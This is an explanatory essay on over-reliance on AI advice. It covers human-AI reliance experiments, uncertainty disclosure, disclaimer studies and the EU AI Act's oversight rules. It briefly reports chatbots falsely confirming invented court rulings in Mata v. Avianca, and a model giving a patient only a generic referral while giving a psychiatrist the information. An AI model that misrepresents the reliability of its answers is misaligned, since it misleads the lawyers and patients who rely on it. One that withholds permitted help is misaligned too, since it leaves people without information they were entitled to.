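# Rules against over-reliance on AI: uncertainty disclosure and human oversight in high-stakes judgements

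## What over-reliance on AI is and which tasks are at stake

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting advice from an AI system when the advice is wrong. Doctors, lawyers, loan officers and members of the public now take AI advice on questions where a mistake can do serious harm, and governments, courts, regulators and professional bodies have responded with rules. Some rules require a statement of how uncertain an AI system's answers are. Others require a person to review the answer or make the decision, or set conditions meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Whether these rules work depends on what goes wrong when someone accepts bad advice, which is harder to identify than the word "over-reliance" suggests.

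### Reliance, trust and automation bias

The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. These terms describe behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the two can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They found only 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those tested novices, so there is little evidence on which to base rules about doctors and judges.

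Automation bias is the human tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mentions this bias by name. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. Careful readers can also check an answer and accept it because they find it convincing, even though it is wrong, and a rule that makes people pay attention will do little to prevent this.

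Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the user first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. This excludes users whose wrong first answer the AI confirmed, because nobody can tell whether advice that matches a first answer had any influence. Hindsight also makes over-reliance hard to judge. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu give an example from earlier work in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI when in doubt is sensible, yet it counts as over-reliance whenever the AI errs. Rule-makers have to judge the habit of deferring rather than the single bad outcome that a court sees, because nobody knows when deciding which answers are wrong.

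### Diagnosis, legal research and credit

A high-stakes epistemic task is one that requires a judgement about what is true and where a mistake does serious harm. Medical diagnosis is the clearest example. A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan, or overrules a correct one, may send a patient with cancer home. In legal research, the judgement is about what the law says. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had invented. In credit assessment, the judgement is about whether an applicant will repay, and bad advice can lead a lender to approve a loan the borrower cannot afford or reject a reliable applicant.

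These tasks differ in how soon people find out whether the AI's advice was right. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and a biopsy may settle a diagnosis within days. A lender who turns away a good borrower on bad advice usually never learns of the mistake, because the lender never sees whether the borrower would have repaid. This matters for any remedy that depends on people learning from their errors.

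### Why less trust can mean more mistakes

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer. Rejecting a "yes" means answering "no", so rejecting a wrong answer gives a right one. The user accepts 81 of the 90 right answers and rejects 3 of the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 84. Accepting every answer would have scored 90. The user over-relied on the AI seven times by accepting wrong answers and under-relied on it nine times by rejecting right ones, so under-reliance caused more of the errors.

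Now suppose a regulator requires a blanket warning on every answer that the system makes mistakes. The user grows warier, accepting only 72 of the right answers and rejecting 5 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 7 cases to 5, but the score also falls, to 77.

Most of the extra rejections were mistakes. Before the warning, the user rejected 12 answers, 3 of them rightly. The warning led to 11 more rejections, and only 2 of those were right. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the AI's answer helps only when that answer is more likely wrong than right. If the AI is right nine times in ten, a rejection without a specific reason for doubt will usually be a mistake, so lowering trust across the board can do harm. A rule has to improve the user's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones by enough to make up for any right answers the user now rejects.

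The same warning would help with a worse AI. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the user accepts and *r* the share of wrong answers that the user rejects, the user's score is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

The warning lowered *a* from 0.9 to 0.8 and raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.5. This change reduces the user's accuracy if *p* is above two-thirds and improves it if *p* is below. With an AI that is right half the time, the user would have gone from 60 to 65. This matters when interpreting laboratory results, because experimenters often give far more wrong advice than a system in ordinary use would.

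In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people right and wrong advice equally often. One treatment highlighted the words about which the AI was least certain. On logic questions from the US law-school admission test, people who had first answered differently from the AI then rejected bad advice 62% of the time, up from 44%. They took good advice 52% of the time, down from 66%, though that drop was not statistically significant. A plain disclaimer worked better on the logic questions, where it improved the balance between good and bad advice taken, but it brought no such improvement when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Some participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and grew more confident in the information.

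Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, the person switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. This 14-point gap is small, which suggests that people were not very good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The AI was right in about three of every five disagreements, so people more often erred by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice.

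### What people do when the AI is wrong

People seem to defend a view they have already formed. They appear to defer to AI much more when they can consult it before committing to an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives the starkest demonstration. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The experimenters randomly assigned them to work alone or with advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got such questions wrong.

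In the first experiment, some participants could ask the live model each question. The share of "I don't know" answers, counting blanks, was 0.36 among those without the AI and 0.06 among those with it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. The share was then 0.44 without the AI and 0.03 with it. In the later experiments, half the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

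| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | No | 0.36 | 0.06 | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers on request | No | 0.44 | 0.03 | – | – |
| 2: stakes explained once | No | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| | Yes | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3: stakes repeated at every question | No | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
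| | Yes | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 4: advice shown unasked | No | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| | Yes | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With no money at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. People with the AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. They were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 in Experiment 2, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

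Putting money at stake helped somewhat. It reduced the average number of questions, out of six, on which people consulted the AI from 5.44 to 4.93 in experiment 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in experiment 3. People also got more answers right, and they said "I don't know" somewhat more often once the stakes appeared beside every question. But their rate of "I don't know" answers was still only 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same stakes and no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on these answers, but the two influences were largely independent. That suggests that people defer partly because they lack a reason to make the effort. Ten cents is a weak incentive, and it is unknown whether a larger penalty or a professional reputation would close more of the gap.

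Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so their study does not measure AI's usual net effect on accuracy. When they put the questions to newer models in July 2026, the models often answered most of them correctly, though all failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives. If the advice is usually good, fewer "I don't know" answers may mostly be a gain, and no one has yet tested whether people give up such answers to the same degree in that case. The experiments isolate how people behave when the AI is wrong. In those cases, a ready answer seems to stop people from asking whether they know enough to answer. Skipping that question is risky in a clinic or a bank, where "I don't know" prompts another test or a call to a colleague.

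AI can also mislead people on questions that are not trick questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 items where the AI's confidence was low and 76 of its answers were wrong. Direct exposure to its answers led people to adopt the wrong ones more often than not. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) hypothesise, without new data, that a long run of satisfactory answers raises people's reliance faster than the system's reliability warrants, and that the mismatch may first become apparent in a case that matters.

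Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments with 1,372 people, they used puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong and a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, and those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The average of the two solving rates with chatbot access is about 51%, so people with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still did slightly better than people working alone.

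The third experiment comes closest to what a good rule would do. Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each answer whether they had been right. People then rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and accepted its right answers slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. They became more selective, whereas a blanket warning risks making people reject good advice too. But this required immediate feedback on every answer, which is available to a lawyer checking citations but not to a loan officer.

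### The tools and what they may cost

Rule-makers have several tools, each of which can reduce the time savings or accuracy that made the AI worth having. Uncertainty disclosure tells the user how likely the AI is to be wrong, either in general or on a particular answer. It can lead people to discard good advice, and Passi and colleagues note that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can make a task take longer. Abstention, where the system declines to answer when it is too uncertain, loses some answers that would have been right. A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to approve every decision before it takes effect, so staff must review easy cases as well as hard ones. Selective review sends only some cases to a person, usually those where the AI is least certain, which takes less staff time but misses errors the AI makes confidently. Looser forms of oversight, in which people monitor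 the system (human-on-the-loop) or set its limits and answer for its results (human-in-command), save more labour but leave more errors to be found afterwards. In the arrangement that Berger and colleagues favour, a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements, which was necessary in 22% to 49% of cases in their datasets. Cognitive forcing makes the user think first, for example by asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, and Kasneci and Kasneci would add a written justification in the user's own words. The main drawback is the extra time it takes. When Bo and colleagues withheld the AI's final figure and left people to work it out from the steps, the time people spent on the advice, relative to the question itself, nearly doubled in the bean-counting task.

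## The case for requiring AI systems to disclose their uncertainty

Disclosing an AI system's uncertainty leaves the decision with the user. The first argument for requiring disclosure is that the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, is best placed to find out how often it is wrong. The provider can run the system on thousands of cases with known answers and see where it fails. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sees only its own cases, and a patient or loan officer sees even fewer. One round of testing by the provider would serve every user, and few users could afford to repeat it.

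Users need providers to disclose uncertainty because an AI system's wrong answers can look just like its right ones. A human adviser who is guessing often hesitates, but a language model can write a guess in the same fluent prose as a well-supported answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) reviews evidence that people treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, a habit that usually works with other people. In one experiment it cites, participants trusted a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one who described the same accident, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Lenders cannot gain that experience if they never learn what happened to the applicants they rejected.

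Competition alone may not lead providers to disclose uncertainty. A hospital has good reason to pay more for a system that indicates when it is guessing, but buyers cannot easily tell whether a system's uncertainty reflects weak evidence or poor ability. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a collection of World Bank reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it was not very capable. Users read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence only after the collection had grown to more than 4,000 reports and refusals had fallen below 10%. This is a single system, but it shows the risk a provider takes by disclosing uncertainty when its rivals do not. A rule that binds all providers removes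 much of that risk.

### Four things a law could require

If an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a law could require its provider to disclose that accuracy rate. The rate helps a hospital decide whether to buy the system and a doctor decide whether to accept its answers by default, but it doesn't show which ten answers are wrong. It also comes from the provider's test cases, and the system may do worse on the hospital's own patients.

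A law could instead require a confidence figure or phrase for each answer. Suppose the system marks 80 answers as high confidence, of which 78 are right, and 20 as low confidence, of which 12 are right. A user with time to check 20 answers can check the low-confidence ones and find eight of the ten errors, whereas checking 20 at random would find two on average. The gain comes entirely from the checking. A user who rejected all 20 as wrong without checking would judge 86 answers correctly instead of the 90 they would get by accepting everything, because most of the low-confidence answers are right.

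A law requiring AI systems to disclose their uncertainty would have to require both calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination, meaning that its confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it printed "90%" beside every answer, but the user would still not know which answers to check.

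A system that withholds answers below a confidence threshold takes away the user's choice of whether to rely on them. If the system withheld the 20 low-confidence answers, the user would receive 80 answers with only two errors but would lose 12 right ones. That is a good exchange for a doctor who can order another test, but a bad one for somebody with no other source of help. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a test of how AI models handle clinical questions, in which a psychiatrist received detailed guidance on safely reducing a dose of medication while a patient with the same problem received only a generic referral, although the model evidently had the information. Users cannot tell from a bare refusal whether a system is unable or unwilling to answer, so a duty to abstain would need to include a duty to give the reason.

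The cheapest way for providers to disclose uncertainty is to put the same generic warning on every answer. This reminds users that errors happen but doesn't show how often or where. Existing chatbot warnings vary from answer to answer, but not always helpfully. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies to test whether disclaimers appeared more often where advice was more dangerous. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could do harm.

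Per-answer disclosure is the most useful of these to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. Karnatak and colleagues want the system to give more than a number. It should also tell the user what to do about a limitation, such as which database to check, and remain cautious when the user asks again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lawyers cited invented rulings. After others questioned whether the rulings existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT if they were real, and it said they were. A confidence figure on the first answer alone would not have affected that later exchange.

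### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring, to state their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus did not change that wording. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*.

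| Possible duty | What it lets a user do | Position under Articles 13, 15 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy rate | Choose a system and decide whether to accept its answers by default | Required for high-risk systems, in the instructions to the deployer |
| Confidence for each answer | Choose which answers to check | No express duty |
| Abstention below a threshold | Look elsewhere when the system is unsure | No express duty |
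| Generic warning of error | Remember that the system makes mistakes | No express duty; users must learn only that they are dealing with an AI |

Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 mentions confidence in a single answer, but Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The text allows a regulator to argue that some outputs, such as a probability of cancer, are impossible to interpret without a measure of uncertainty, but it does not require that reading.

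The instructions with the accuracy figures also go to the deployer, not to the person using the system's output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees who use a system on their organisation's behalf are not separate deployers. People who use AI for private purposes are not deployers either. A hospital therefore receives the figures, and its radiologists depend on it to pass them on. Article 14, on human oversight, does, however, require that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations. Neither the instructions requirement nor Article 14 gives the patient any information. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

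Members of the public who consult a chatbot get much less information. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission expects the notice to help people calibrate their trust. It can help only slightly, because it is the same for a system that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. People who open a famous chatbot usually know that it is an AI, so under the exception for obvious cases they may not get the notice.

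On 6 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed key medical device requirements for software that supports clinical decisions, as Goodman and Morgan (2026) report in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*.

### What happened to voluntary warnings

Where the law requires no warning, providers decide whether to give one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that newer chatbots rarely give one. The study put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models dating from 2022 to 2025, and counted the answers that said the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

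The decline is large, but the study has two limitations. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the study compares older models with newer ones and does not record what users saw in each year.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the rate of disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images, and the rates they give for the four 2025 models average about 10%. On that calculation, the rate roughly halved, and nearly all the remaining disclaimers came from Gemini.

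Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues counted both disclaimers and such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. Both studies tested several of the same models, including Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers told the patient plainly, or urgently, to see a professional. The questions may explain part of the gap, because Reis and colleagues chose patients with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom a referral is the natural reply.

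Newer models had therefore largely stopped stating their own limits. Referrals are useful to patients, and all four models in the later study gave stronger ones for more urgent cases. But the urgency of a case does not show how uncertain the answer is, since a model may be right about chest pain and wrong about a mild rash. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so their results cannot show whether referrals were more common where the models were wrong.

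Disclaimer rates vary widely in other studies. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain that included ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. Yet *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, on children's hip X-rays, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to zero in the November version. The studies used different prompts and definitions, so these figures do not form a trend. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by chatbot, suggesting that they depended more on software changes than on the patient's complaint.

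There is strong evidence that voluntary warnings are unreliable, though the evidence that they have steadily declined is weaker than the headline figures suggest. A user cannot know whether a warning is missing because the answer is safe or because the provider updated the model. That supports a legal duty to disclose something, but it is a poor argument for the compulsory disclaimer that Sharma and colleagues propose for every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case and the type of question. They found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so part of the decline may have occurred because disclaimers were less needed. A blanket warning on a system that is usually right can also make its users less accurate.

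### Disclosing sources and limits

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would replace generic AI-use labels with a duty to disclose what the AI did and did not do. Users would learn whether the system had checked sources, whether a claim had support or was conjecture, and whether the system could have declined to answer. The disclosure would also have to make clear when an answer's confident tone was only a matter of style.

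The reasoning behind the proposal depends partly on a disputed claim, that language models cannot monitor their own uncertainty at all and that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is just more generated text. If this is right, a law requiring confidence figures would produce meaningless numbers. But much of the proposal does not depend on the claim. A system's software can log whether it retrieved a document before answering, and an auditor can check the log without settling whether the model can monitor its own uncertainty. This makes disclosure of sources easier to enforce than disclosure of confidence.

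Providers can satisfy a duty to cite sources in form only. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a study in which commercial legal research tools, built to link their answers to real sources, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of the wrong answers cited a real case for a proposition it did not support. A lawyer can expose an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the claim, so citing a real case may make a bad answer more convincing and slower to check. A useful duty would have to require providers to identify the passage that supports each claim. They could comply by displaying the passage, which would at least shorten the lawyer's work.

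### Do people read disclosures?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object to mandated disclosure in general. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation. People do not read loan documents, consent forms and terms of service, or they do not understand them or use them when making decisions. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure seems inexpensive and offends few people, but each new form leaves readers with less attention for the others.

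This objection applies to much of what the AI Act requires, since an accuracy figure in a set of instructions is the kind of text people skip. It applies less to organisations that buy AI systems. A hospital's purchasing team can compare accuracy figures from several providers, and has good reason to do so, even if no doctor opens the instructions.

In the doctor's case, defenders of disclosure reply instead that a cue at the moment of decision differs from a document. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a system should show its limits while the user is deciding whether to rely on the answer, and they distinguish this from a generic disclaimer. A mark beside one doubtful answer takes a second to read, applies to the decision at hand and leaves the user time to check. Users also have a reason to look at the mark because it varies from answer to answer, whereas one that never changed would soon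 become easy to ignore.

Reis and colleagues cite mixed evidence on simple disclaimers. One study suggested that disclaimers alone do little to change how people perceive or use AI content. In another, people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Good timing may therefore help, at least when the disclaimer suggests an action.

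However, a disclosure that users notice can mislead them if it is wrong. Karnatak and colleagues use the term "misinformed deference" for cases where people pay close attention to an inaccurate signal of reliability. They cite evidence that the confidence models express in words is often close to certainty whether or not the answer is right. A false "95% confident" beside a wrong diagnosis may persuade a careful doctor to skip a second test, whereas an unread document would leave the doctor no worse informed. The more effective a cue is at the moment of decision, the more harm it can do when it is inaccurate, so a law requiring such cues would also need to set an accuracy standard and make providers prove that they meet it.

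## The case for requiring a human to review or decide

Uncertainty disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. A rule requiring human review makes a particular person responsible for acting. That person must check the AI's output, make the decision, or at least be able to stop the system.

Supporters of such rules usually argue first that a person may catch the AI's mistakes. For example, a radiologist who has examined the patient may see that the AI's reading of a scan cannot be right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament opinion that called for "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training". The Parliament also warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and it saw training as part of the solution.

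As with warnings, however, the benefit of catching errors disappears if the reviewer also rejects too many right answers. Some financial regulators doubt that reviewing every decision is worthwhile.

People can also consider what the data leave out. A credit model may register a sharp fall in an applicant's income, while a loan officer can find out that the applicant was on parental leave and has since returned to work. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring case where the data leave out the law. The provider of a recruitment system treats its selections as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selections count as unfair under the provider's test, although picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A person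 can read the applications and apply EU equality law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. A careless or prejudiced overseer could use the same freedom to explain away a real problem.

Another reason is that somebody should be accountable for the decision. A doctor can lose her licence over a bad diagnosis and a judge has to give reasons, whereas an AI system faces no such consequences. This argument assumes that the person could have changed the result. A reviewer without the time or authority to overturn the AI will take the blame for a decision that the software made in practice.

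Finally, human review gives the affected person someone to contest the decision with. A rejected applicant can explain a mistake in the file, and a reviewer can ask questions the form didn't anticipate. This matters even more in court, where, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the only way to check whether a judgment was correct is through another legal procedure, such as an appeal. If so, a hearing before a person is part of what makes the ruling valid.

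If reviewers miss most errors, or overturn as many right answers as wrong ones, the argument that human review improves decisions fails. The arguments based on accountability and the ability to contest a decision would still hold, because a person may deserve an answer from a human even when the human is no more accurate than the machine. But those arguments support a hearing for people who want one more strongly than they support review of every case.

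### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed general rule on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

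Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which the deployer uses it. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, a provider of credit-scoring software might build in a button that reverses a refusal and tell banks to have a second officer look at borderline scores.

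Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand the system (a).** Overseers must be able to grasp its capacities and limitations and to monitor it for faults and unexpected performance.
- **Remain aware of automation bias (b).** The text defines this as the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. It singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision.
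- **Interpret the output (c).** A loan officer would need to know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or a place in a ranking.
- **Disregard the output (d).** Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output.
- **Stop the system (e).** They must have a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

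These clauses concern what overseers can do, so a bank could comply with paragraph 4 while its officers let thousands of scores take effect without looking at them, provided the officers could step in and this level of oversight suited the risk. The paragraph therefore permits human-on-the-loop oversight as well as human-in-the-loop approval. The power to override is also of little use to an officer whose manager penalises overrides, a problem Article 14 does not address.

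Paragraph 5 is the only part of the article that requires people to check individual results. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because two checkers catch more false matches when their errors are independent. If each approves one in five false matches, only one in 25 gets past two independent checkers, but one in five still gets through if the second checker simply follows the first. Two people who work apart may also make the same mistake if both see the system's confidence score before they look at the faces, and the text does not forbid this. Requiring both to approve a match also means rejecting more true ones. If each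 checker wrongly rejects one true match in ten, two independent checkers will between them reject 19%. That may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A mistaken identification in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty or their asylum claim, so the exception can remove the check where people most need it.

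### When the duties begin

Article 14 does not yet apply. High-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. For stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, they start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

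Many systems will be exempt for longer. The duties apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14. The provider could also keep selling copies of the same model, as long as the design stayed the same. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

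Article 14 may also apply more narrowly to medical AI. The Digital Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit some requirements of the AI Act, including human oversight, for products whose own safety law provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

The Digital Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development" of it, but are expressly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), in practice organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need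 not certify each person's competence.

The Act still contains the more demanding rule for high-risk systems. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But this rule is postponed until December 2027, and until then a bank's loan officers are covered only by the softened literacy duty.

### Why a duty of awareness may not work

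Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will do much to reduce the bias, partly because it places the duty on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the organisations that should bear it.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the system's design, how the screen presents an answer, and the instructions. Psychologists have also linked the bias to factors such as tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment and whether the user has to account for the outcome, most of which the deployer controls. For example, a provider can write a good warning but has no influence over a hospital that gives a radiologist twice as many scans as she can read carefully.

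Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by interpreting Article 26(2). It does not mention automation bias, but they argue that the "necessary" competence and training must include awareness of this risk, which Article 14 names. On this reading, deployers share the duty to address the causes of automation bias that they control. The argument is plausible, though no court can test it until the provisions apply.

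Laux and Ruschemeier also expect many providers to treat the duty as one of notification. A provider could, for example, put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and do nothing more. They reject this view because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they take to mean that a provider must find out whether its measures work. They would go further and have the law target the bias itself. Lighter workloads, for example, may reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it.

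Enforcement would be difficult even on the stricter reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a regulator can rarely infer it from one bad decision. A loan officer who approved a wrong score may have followed it blindly, or may have studied the file and made the same mistake. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias through experiments involving many decisions, which would be slow and expensive to arrange for a lawsuit. The regulator would also need to know the right decision, and for a loan refusal or a disputed hiring process there may be no agreed answer to compare with the overseer's.

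Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable form of proof for now. Experts could examine the conditions of the review, including what overseers knew about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. Time stamps showing that an officer approved 200 files in ten minutes would be better evidence of how much attention she paid than any single mistake.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with what is known about its causes and remedies. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement. A bank could, for instance, add files with known errors to the queue and count how many its officers caught. They think lawmakers will be reluctant to require such an expensive measure everywhere, and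 suggest a checklist as an alternative. A checklist would be easier to enforce, but a firm could complete it without catching any more errors.

Article 14 also warns against over-reliance but does not mention under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier think this may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first and tolerate the human error that results. A provider anxious to comply might then design a system that nudges people towards rejecting its answers. The provider would bear few of the consequences, which would fall on the deployer and on people such as a patient whose doctor dismissed a correct diagnosis. If the system were accurate, this design could easily cause more mistakes than it prevented.

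The law also lets some systems in Annex III fields escape the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk. One way to qualify is that the system does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. If automation bias turns the review into a formality, the system may be exempt because of a safeguard that does not work, and Article 14 will not apply to correct the problem. Systems that profile individuals, as credit scoring does, cannot use this exemption because they always count as high-risk.

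### Did a person really decide?

Data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone, so courts need a way to tell whether a person took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

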